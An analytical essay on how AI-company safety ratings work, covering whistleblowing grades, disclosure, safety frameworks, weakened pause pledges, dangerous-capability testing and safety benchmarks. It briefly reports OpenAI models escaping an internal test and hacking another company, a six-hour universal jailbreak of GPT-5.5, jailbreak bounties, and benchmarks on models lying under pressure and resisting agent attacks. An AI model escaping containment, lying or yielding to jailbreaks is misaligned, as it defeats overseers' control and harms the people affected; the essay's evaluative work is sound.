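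Wynn-Williams's dispute with Meta is over a memoir, not a report that a model was dangerous. Still, a Meta engineer deciding whether to speak publicly about a model would be sensible to give what happened to her more weight than the policy's wording. Reviewers told the Institute that the case had lowered Meta's grade, which was a D+.

Other entries in the track record are harder to interpret. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, but the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. A Google employee in Britain claimed that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager, but a judge dismissed all her claims. Alibaba's entry dates from 2021, when the company fired a woman who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The Institute advises reviewers to give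 evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, but leaves them to decide how much an unproven allegation should count.

### Is missing evidence the same as bad practice?

The Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and no reported case of retaliation. Some reviewers said there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any incidents. All three companies received an F for governance.

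The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek and Z.ai each a D in this domain. The July 2026 grading sheets record no new incident at either company, so the lower grades may reflect a change in how reviewers treated silence more than a change in the companies' conduct.

The absence of a published policy is stronger evidence against a company when companies with good policies usually publish them. Suppose that half of all companies have good whistleblowing policies, and that 80% of those companies publish them, compared with 10% of the rest. A company that publishes no policy then has an 18% chance of having a good one. But if only 20% of companies with good policies publish them, because local custom doesn't encourage it, the absence of a published policy is almost uninformative, since it lowers the chance only from 50% to 47%.

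The second case is probably closer to the situation in China, which has no legal framework for protecting people who report dangers from AI. A clean record is weak evidence there too. Beijing has reportedly told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so outsiders might never hear about a dismissal that would be widely reported in California.

The three whistleblowing indicators call for different treatment. A company that publishes no policy fails the indicator on publication, because that indicator measures openness. The Institute can't know the quality of a policy it hasn't seen, but it gives 0 points wherever it has no information. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions and scored 0.0, the same score it would have received if it had answered them all and said it had no protections.

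Giving zeros for silence discourages secrecy, because a company with a bad policy would do better by hiding it if silence earned a neutral mark. That justifies a low grade as an incentive, but the grade may not describe the company accurately. An F in this domain officially means that the company has no credible framework for accountability, and nobody outside DeepSeek can know whether that is true of DeepSeek. A separate mark for "not disclosed" would be more accurate and would keep most of the pressure to disclose.

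### Who discloses what

A low grade for silence is easier to justify in Information Sharing, because disclosure is mostly what the domain measures. Two of its ten indicators concern technical documents. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. A behaviour specification is a longer document on how the company wants its models to act, including when instructions conflict. Five more indicators record whether a company has taken part in something voluntary:

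- a reporting scheme on AI safety that the G7 countries launched in 2025, known as the Hiroshima process
- the European Union's code of practice
- the commitments made in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework
- the Institute's own survey
- the Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

| Company | System prompts | Behaviour specification | G7 report | EU code | Seoul commitments | Survey |
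|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for its apps | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | No | Promised | No | Declined | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Some | No | No | Safety chapter only | Signed | No |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | No stance | Signed, no framework | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | No stance | Not signed | No |
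| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No stance | Not signed | No |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Signed | Signed, no framework | No |

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders check one cause of a chatbot's behaviour. xAI began publishing its prompts after two unauthorised changes in 2025, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements. As of June 2026, xAI had not updated the published prompts since December 2025. Anthropic's published prompts omit descriptions of the tools its models can use, and don't apply to customers who use the models through its API.

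OpenAI's behaviour specification is about 28,000 words long and ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers and users. Anthropic's puts safety first, followed by ethics, the company's guidelines and helpfulness. Outsiders can test a model against these documents, but publishing one doesn't show that the model follows it.

Signatures are weaker evidence, since Z.ai and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments but neither has published a safety framework. The three Chinese companies could hardly be expected to join a G7 scheme because, as the Institute notes beside their entries, they aren't based in a G7 country.

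The incident indicator covers whether a company reports serious incidents to governments and the public. Anthropic has written procedures for notifying authorities. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on people who misuse its models, but it told the Institute that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body. New laws will make such policies less important. California's law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's requires it within 72 hours.

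Four American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) have also agreed to exchange information about threats and dangerous capabilities. Their industry body announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had shared what.

The last two indicators cover what companies say and do in public debate. One rewards leaders for discussing catastrophic risks openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, while Mistral's, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". Mensch states his opinion openly but earns a low mark for it. The indicator would measure transparency better if it rewarded leaders for disclosing evidence about their models, whatever they concluded from it.

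The other indicator tracks lobbying. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, and it endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill, but its co-founder Greg Brockman helped found a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome regulation. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups. Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill.

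The evidence on lobbying isn't always consistent. The Institute reports in its summary that reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, but the grading sheet given to reviewers lists OpenAI as having "No public stance" on the law. The same sheet describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California not to add requirements of its own, which a reviewer could reasonably read as opposition.

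The domain's grading scale gives higher grades to companies that advocate stronger safety standards and only a C to those that stay neutral on regulation. This makes sense if the proposed laws are good. Mensch argues that large companies exaggerate the dangers to get rules that shut out smaller competitors. A rater who agreed with him would see Anthropic's support for regulation as self-interest, so the score depends on political judgment as well as facts.

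### Points for the survey and the superintelligence statement

The Institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presented participation in the survey as a win for transparency. This view has some merit, because the Institute publishes the answers and other researchers can use them too.

But companies that answer the survey already benefit in other domains. Google DeepMind publishes no whistleblowing policy, and its policy score of 5.6 is based on its answers to the Institute's survey. Giving it more credit for replying rewards the same openness twice. A company that put every relevant document on its own website and ignored the survey would still lose marks, even though the public would know more about it. It would be fairer to let answers improve a company's grades wherever they are informative and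 give no credit for replying.

An endorsement of the superintelligence statement is weak evidence of how a company handles the danger. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only company leader whose signature the Institute records. Yet Z.ai received an F for Existential Safety, and the company confirmed in its survey answers that it has no public strategy for controlling such systems. The Institute also counts signatures from employees of Anthropic (six), Google DeepMind (five) and OpenAI (four), but they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

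## How are published safety frameworks scored?

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had one. The most detailed comparison, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria.

### SaferAI's method

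The researchers adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divided them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

- Risk identification covers how a company finds out what its models could do wrong, including dangers that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know that it was near the limit.
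- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, and how the company checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the results.

Within a dimension, some criteria count far more than others. Covering the main risks in the research literature is worth 5% of the overall score. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth 3.25%, and a public description of the company's governance structure is worth about 0.4%.

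A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 means that the company doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it merely acknowledges it, 25% that it covers it partially with few details, and 50% that it has a structured approach with important gaps. At 75%, only minor gaps remain. The middle scores are 25 points apart, so a small difference of opinion about one passage can change a score by that much.

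One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two others then checked that the first two had treated the companies consistently. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI publishes the mark, the passages behind it, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. A company that objects to a mark can therefore see which sentence lost it points. This isn't possible with the AI Safety Index's confidential grades.

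SaferAI gives lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for "will", because readers can't tell from "may" what the company will do. In February 2025, for example, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it changed this to "we may notify". It also replaced "would" with "may" in other commitments, and its marks fell on several criteria.

The researchers read only the frameworks. For its first ratings in 2024, SaferAI used everything a company published, including system cards and research papers. It changed its approach partly because large companies publish more, and partly because a paper may describe something a company did only once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but outsiders can't tell from that paper whether the company still does it. The disadvantage is that a company gets no credit for good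 work that it leaves out of its framework.

### Risk tolerance and the indicators that go with it

Much of the scoring depends on three terms. A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. A key risk indicator is a measure of how dangerous a model has become, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach its own required level.

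Suppose Tarn Systems, the imaginary chatbot company, decides to accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals will use its next model to cause more than $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. It chooses a set of professional hacking exercises as its risk indicator. Its analysts estimate that, without safeguards, a model able to complete 60% of the exercises would create a 5% chance per year of damage on that scale. The safeguards must therefore cut that risk by at least four fifths.

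Blocking 90% of harmful requests would be enough if criminals tried only once, since a tenth of 5% is 0.5%, but they can reword a request and try again. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The remaining risk is then 5% × 0.65, or about 3.3% per year, more than three times what Tarn said it would accept. If the safeguards block 99% of requests, the chance of a success in ten attempts falls to 9.6% and the remaining risk to about 0.5%.

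Tarn writes that if a model completes 60% of the exercises, the safeguards must block at least 99% of harmful requests. Its new model completes 62%, and the safeguards block 97%. The remaining risk is about 1.3%, so Tarn has to hold the model back until it improves the safeguards.

The 5% is the weak point, because in practice it would be little better than an educated guess. Writing it down is still useful, because outsiders can challenge the estimate and see whether the company later raises its tolerance from 1% to 3%.

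None of the twelve companies has published anything this complete. xAI describes the harm it wants to prevent as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states what probability of such harm it would accept.

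Some risk indicators contain numbers. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Numbers for safeguards are much rarer. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets on preventing misuse. As an example of what is missing, Stelling and colleagues suggest requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards succeed.

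### Scoring one passage

SaferAI's criterion on halting development, for example, covers whether a company commits to pausing development or deployment whenever it can't show that its safeguards meet the required level. SaferAI also looks for processes for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable and for withdrawing a model already in use.

SaferAI scored version 2.2 (May 2025) of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted safeguards into levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became that capable before the security was ready. It also promised to withdraw a deployed model if it could not find adequate interim protection.

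SaferAI gave this 50%. The pause was a firm commitment, but the chief executive and another senior official could approve interim measures instead, and Anthropic hadn't said in advance what those would be. SaferAI also wanted Anthropic to state the level at which risk becomes unacceptable and to explain in more detail how it would withdraw a model.

Google DeepMind got 10% on the same criterion. It wrote that external releases and large internal ones would go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" had judged the case for safety adequate. This suggests that an inadequate case would stop a release, but Google DeepMind didn't commit to halting development.

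The difference between 50% and 10% seems right. OpenAI, Meta and xAI also received 50%, though xAI's score is harder to understand. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI itself calls this heavily hedged, and a lower mark would have been more consistent with SaferAI's own rule on discretionary wording.

### What the twelve frameworks scored

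| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
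| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

These scores are low partly because SaferAI compares a young industry with industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Cohere's score also reflects a disagreement about what a framework is for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere argues that research on some catastrophic risks is too immature to support thresholds, and that the company should concentrate on risks it can observe today.

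Almost every company scored poorly in three areas. None scored above 10% for looking for unknown types of risk before release. OpenAI's first framework had included a dedicated programme for this, but the company later dropped it. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model, which SaferAI calls assurance processes, was 6%. Interpretability is one possible source of the evidence these safeguards need. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%.

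The bottom row of the table describes an imaginary company that earns, on each criterion, the highest mark any company received. SaferAI combined these marks using the normal weights. The result is 54%, three times the median, based only on practices that at least one company has already put in writing. The abstract gives 51%, apparently because the paper's summary table uses 28% for risk analysis, which is OpenAI's score, rather than the 39% in the detailed results.

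Governance has the highest ceiling, 75%, because companies can copy much of it from banks, airlines and nuclear operators, which have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors. Most of these arrangements already exist at one AI company or another. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk; OpenAI and Naver have board committees; Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer; and Microsoft subjects its framework to internal audit. But few companies have more than one or two, and the median governance score is only 20%.

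For risk analysis, where the ceiling is 39%, Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet. That is probably true of showing that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a given limit. It is a less convincing explanation for why all twelve companies scored zero for stating their risk tolerance fully in numbers. A company needs no new science to publish the probability of disaster it is willing to accept, but it would then have to defend that choice, possibly in court. Reluctance seems at least as likely a reason for the zeros as not knowing how to set a limit.

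The ceiling also depends on companies whose promises may have been easy to make. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A developer of less capable models can promise strict measures knowing that it may never have to take them.

G42's third place needs particular caution because SaferAI, as it discloses, helped write the G42 framework it was scoring. Removing G42 would lower the governance ceiling only to about 70%, so the finding that governance has the most room for easy improvement doesn't depend on G42.

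### How the pause commitments weakened

In the early frameworks, a pause was the final safeguard. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) described "red lines", levels of danger at which a developer had to stop and work out how to make the system safe before continuing. The four companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised for weakening their pause pledges did so in different ways.

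When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it still promised to halt development at its highest capability level, Critical, if safeguards were inadequate. But it added a marginal risk clause, which lets OpenAI judge whether its safeguards are adequate partly by what competitors are doing. If another company has already released something equally dangerous, OpenAI can argue that its own release adds little risk.

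Google DeepMind made its safeguards depend on other companies in two stages. After the first version of its framework, it added a condition that the whole industry should adopt the measures. Version 3.0, from September 2025, let the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. For models that could automate AI research, the company recommends exceptionally strong security but insists that the whole field must adopt it, partly because such security would hinder innovation.

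Google DeepMind also made other parts of its framework vaguer. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that make AI research substantially faster, for example twice as fast as in 2020–2024. Version 3.0 replaced the 2020–2024 baseline with "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI's summary still praises the company for those councils, although SaferAI's detailed marks reflect their removal.

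Meta's pledge to stop development already had a large exception in the version SaferAI scored. The pledge applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta could be free to continue if a rival had an equally dangerous model. The Institute's summary doesn't describe how Meta weakened the pledge.

Anthropic moved furthest from its original position. Version 2.2 of its framework already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. It had also loosened its security standard on insider threats a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral pause commitments in version 3.

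Anthropic published a long explanation of that last change, arguing in part that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. If a finding of danger automatically triggers an expensive halt, staff have a reason to avoid finding danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, has made the competitive argument more directly, warning that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on with weaker safeguards.

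The Index's reviewers weren't persuaded by the changes, which they called a "moving goalpost" and argued had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change and Google DeepMind to restore its commitments.

The companies have a point about misuse, because one company's pause won't stop many criminals if they can get the same help from another model. But the argument is much weaker for the company with the most capable model, because no rival yet offers the same capabilities. It also doesn't apply to the danger of losing control of a model, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own system any safer.

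The exception becomes a bigger problem when several companies adopt it. Suppose two developers both require safeguards that block 99% of harmful requests. One is late with a release and settles for 95%. The other can then adopt 95% too, arguing that this adds little risk. When the first later settles for 90%, the second can follow again. Neither has broken its framework, but both now let through ten times as many harmful requests as they originally allowed.

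By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify, and no company promised to go first. They left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. This is a reasonable negotiating position, but it doesn't replace what the companies gave up, because a customer or regulator can't hold any one of them to it.

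SaferAI's scores don't reflect Anthropic's change, because its assessment closed before version 3 came out. If Anthropic's mark on the halting criterion fell from 50% to zero and nothing else changed, the company's overall score would drop by about 1.6 points under SaferAI's weights, enough to put it just behind OpenAI. It's debatable whether that is the right deduction for abandoning a framework's central promise, and someone who thinks only a pause would help in an emergency would deduct much more.

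### A promise can be present without being good

SaferAI acknowledges that it can assess whether a company has committed to a process, but not whether the process is any good. Tarn Systems could raise its threshold from 60% of the hacking exercises to 95%, which would make it almost useless as a warning, and still score well for having a threshold. A company could also earn marks for outside audits while choosing auditors who lack expertise or independence.

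SaferAI can't tell whether companies keep their promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

The wording of the scale can obscure this limitation. SaferAI's description of a 75% score is that "implementation appears thorough", although its researchers have seen only a document. When SaferAI published an earlier round of scores in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary way. Readers could easily think this described what happens inside the company. It is safer to interpret Anthropic's 34% as meaning that its written promises covered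 about a third of what SaferAI would like to see, weighted by importance.

The method is still useful for catching vagueness. SaferAI's marks show where a company hasn't said when it would stop, and so can't be accused of failing to stop. The marks also make it possible to compare versions of a company's framework, which is how SaferAI could list the promises that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened without explanation.

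### Asking whether a framework would work

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a different approach in September 2024, when only four companies had frameworks. Their rubric divides seven criteria into 21 indicators, and graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, including E.

Graders judge a framework's effectiveness by how likely it is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it, and by whether it allows for mistakes and surprises. They judge adherence by how hard the promises are to keep, how likely the company is to keep them, and whether the staff responsible have enough authority and resources. The last two criteria are how clearly outsiders can understand the commitments and whether independent experts check them.

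The questions about adherence would have been useful for grading the pause pledges. Someone grading Anthropic's framework in 2024 would have had to consider whether Anthropic had a realistic incentive to stop training while OpenAI continued. A doubtful grader could have given the pledge a high mark for credibility and a low one for compliance. SaferAI's method has no equivalent mark for compliance, so a bold promise that a company is unlikely to keep scores higher than a modest one that it will keep.

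The paper that sets out the rubric suggests three ways to use it. In a survey, ideally more than 20 independent experts would grade a framework and explain their reasons. In a Delphi study, experts would grade the framework and discuss one another's anonymous reasons in a workshop, and could then change their grades. In an audit, a small team would see confidential documents and have access to key staff. Only an audit could show whether a company follows its own framework, and the company would have to agree to the audit.

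The paper poses better questions, but the answers are less certain. It acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure, that experts might disagree about them, and that neighbouring grades might be difficult to tell apart. The seven criteria are unweighted, although the paper acknowledges that they are probably not equally important. The only published sample grades are for five invented frameworks.

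Stelling and colleagues consider criteria such as "robustness" too general for a company to act on. They expect a framework that scores well on their 65 criteria to score well on the rubric too. That may be true for clarity and outside scrutiny, but it is much less likely for effectiveness, because Stelling and colleagues can't themselves tell a well-chosen threshold from a bad one.

The AI Safety Index combines parts of both approaches. Its reviewers judge frameworks on SaferAI's four dimensions but choose the weights themselves. They can also consider factors that SaferAI's method excludes, such as whether a company has recently abandoned a promise or what the law requires of it.

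SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework, so Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral don't appear in its table. The Index also grades companies without one. In July 2026 its reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, though neither had published one. Chinese regulation can't fully explain the D- grades, because DeepSeek got an F under the same national rules and also has no framework.

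The reviewers are also free to give a broken pause pledge more weight than SaferAI's 3.25%. In July 2026, they gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the best grade in the domain, five months after the company dropped its pledge. Perhaps they took the change into account and still found the rest of the framework better than its competitors'. The individual grades and weights are confidential, so readers can't tell how much dropping the pledge lowered Anthropic's grade, if at all.

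## What do the ratings learn from tests of the models?

A company's safety framework describes how it intends to test its models. In the Risk Assessment domain of the AI Safety Index, reviewers grade the tests the company ran on its current flagship model. In the Current Harms domain, they grade the models' behavior, the harm the models have done, and several company policies. These two domains assess the models most directly, but most of their indicators still concern what the company does.

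### Procedures and outcomes

An indicator can score a procedure, such as whether a company tested a model's hacking skills and published the result, or an outcome, such as how often the model lied in a test. All six indicators in Risk Assessment score procedures. Of the nine in Current Harms, four score benchmark results, which are outcomes. Another four (on fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy and military work) mostly score the company's practices and policies. The ninth, on major safety incidents, scores both the harm and the company's response.

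Ten of the fifteen indicators score procedures or policies, four score outcomes and one scores both. No indicator in the other four domains scores a model's behaviour. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of a company's overall score.

When raters score procedures, a company can earn credit for discovering that its model is dangerous. Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". DeepSeek published no such assessment of V4. Meta deserves the higher mark, because otherwise a company would do best by not testing for dangers. However, the Future of Life Institute's grading scale requires both excellent tests and "no serious harm potential" for an A in Risk Assessment,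 so a reviewer could mark a company down for what its tests found.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Institute sorts companies' tests into five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests in all five. OpenAI reported none on manipulation, although two reviewers said it had the broadest coverage of risks.

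In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.5 answered three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI had also given the test to 12 people with PhDs, and a score of 36.4% would beat about 80% of them. Some older tests are now too easy to show which of two models is more dangerous, because both score close to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96% on a set of 35 hacking challenges with one attempt at each, and Anthropic acknowledges that the latest models score at or near the maximum on nearly all tests of this type.

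Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software. The Institute didn't count this as risk assessment because Z.ai had published the score as a measure of the model's ability. To make it a safety test, Z.ai would have had to say what score would be worrying and what it would do if a model reached that score.

A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The second indicator covers how openly a company describes its elicitation, meaning its efforts to draw out a model's full abilities. Testers can give the model tools, more time to reason or more attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a hacking challenge on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic,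 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all described several techniques, while xAI described only the removal of safeguards.

Tests also need to cover the version that the public gets. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. In the survey, it chose the answer that it had described all such changes in its documentation, but added that it hadn't mentioned them in the model card.

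### Trials with people

Human uplift trials are controlled trials of whether a model helps people with a harmful task. For example, researchers might ask 100 novices to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a weapon. If 5 of the 50 with only internet access succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 who also have the model, the model has tripled the success rate. Written questions can't measure this effect, because much of laboratory work is practical skill that people don't learn from text.

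No company reported an uplift trial for the flagship model the Institute graded, and one reviewer called the gap "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run trials with its previous model, Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had tested whether models including Gemini 2.5 Pro helped novices with laboratory work. If one of these earlier models gave dangerous help, its more capable successor probably would too, but a reassuring result for the earlier model doesn't show that the successor is safe.

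Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants to measure how well Gemini 3.1 Pro could manipulate their beliefs. The Institute didn't count it as an uplift trial, which seems reasonable because the study measured the model's effect on its users rather than what it helped them do to others.

### Outside testers

In an independent review, outsiders check whether the results of a company's own tests are accurate, whether the tests were hard enough and whether the conclusions follow from the results. The Institute found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies. Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2028, but the auditors will check whether the developers comply with their frameworks.

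External testing, in which outsiders run their own tests before release, is more common. OpenAI gave the British and American governments' testing institutes and at least three private organisations access to GPT-5.5. Anthropic named only one outside tester for Opus 4.7, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Z.ai said it had commissioned no such testing.

These testers are only partly independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer them payment, though they say it doesn't depend on the results. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what the testers found. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, and testers need its approval to publish results from tests done before a release.

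OpenAI also told the Institute that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A model can cause harm before its release. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test and hacked another company. The Institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, but the Institute's grading sheet records that Meta finished external tests before broad internal use.

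A company can earn credit for having its model tested even if the test leaves the main safety question unanswered. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which is a way around the model's safeguards that works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A reviewer can reasonably credit OpenAI for inviting AISI, but outsiders still had only the company's word that the released model was secure.

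The last indicator in the domain covers bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements. xAI pays for ordinary security bugs but explicitly excludes flaws in its models' behaviour. The Institute praises Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, yet in the grading sheet it describes Meta's programme as restricted to privacy and security issues.

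### What two benchmarks measure

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests into a score from 0 to 1. In one, HarmBench, testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. Another, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything could otherwise look perfectly safe. A third, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to look for social bias.

MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure. For example, a model might correctly state that a product failed a safety test, and then be told to act as the manufacturer's press officer. If it then tells a journalist who asks about the test that the product passed, it has lied. A model that believed the product had passed would be wrong but not dishonest. MASK is one of six tests that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes on a dashboard. Another, Agent Red Teaming, measures how well models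 resist attacks while carrying out tasks.

The Institute supplied these scores to its reviewers. Higher is better for HELM Safety and BBQ, and lower is better for the other two.

| Company | Model | HELM Safety | BBQ alone | MASK | Agent Red Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 17.1 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 9.9 | 41.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.00 | 53.8 | 68.0 |
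| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 48.3 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.49 | 32.6 | 90.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.94 | 38.5 | no score |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 58.6 | 90.9 |

Meta has no scores on any of the four benchmark indicators, so its D- in Current Harms must be based on the other five indicators. The models tested on the benchmarks also don't always match those in Risk Assessment, where reviewers saw xAI's tests of Grok 4.1 rather than Grok 4.3.

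Some of the scores are suspect. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.33, yet Gemini scored 0.00 and Mistral's model 0.14. Both models may have answered in the wrong format, since an answer counts only if it matches the expected text exactly. Gemini's average of 0.87 matches its other scores only if the BBQ zero is left out. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70. Mistral's average does include its BBQ score, and would rise to about 0.8 without it, roughly level with DeepSeek's published score.

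The Institute appears to mislabel the results of the Center for AI Safety's virology test. It describes the score as the rate at which a model refuses hazardous questions, and lists 100 for DeepSeek. But it averages this score with five others on which lower is better, so the 100 probably means that DeepSeek's model refused none of the questions. A reviewer who took the description literally would have concluded that the model refused all of them.

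The dashboard can still be informative, because its tests measure more than general ability. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety reported in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general benchmarks but trailed other leading models on safety.

### Why benchmarks are a floor

Reviewers described good benchmark scores as evidence of "basic functionality", and the Institute advises readers to treat them as a minimum standard. A poor score reveals a problem, but a model can meet that standard and still fail in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

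Many benchmark questions are easier than what determined users try. GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 on HarmBench, close to perfect, but 41.5 on Agent Red Teaming, where a perfect score is zero. In *A Safety Report*, most models did well on tests of refusing harmful requests, but even the most robust model, GPT-5.2, scored only 82% under worst-case attacks.

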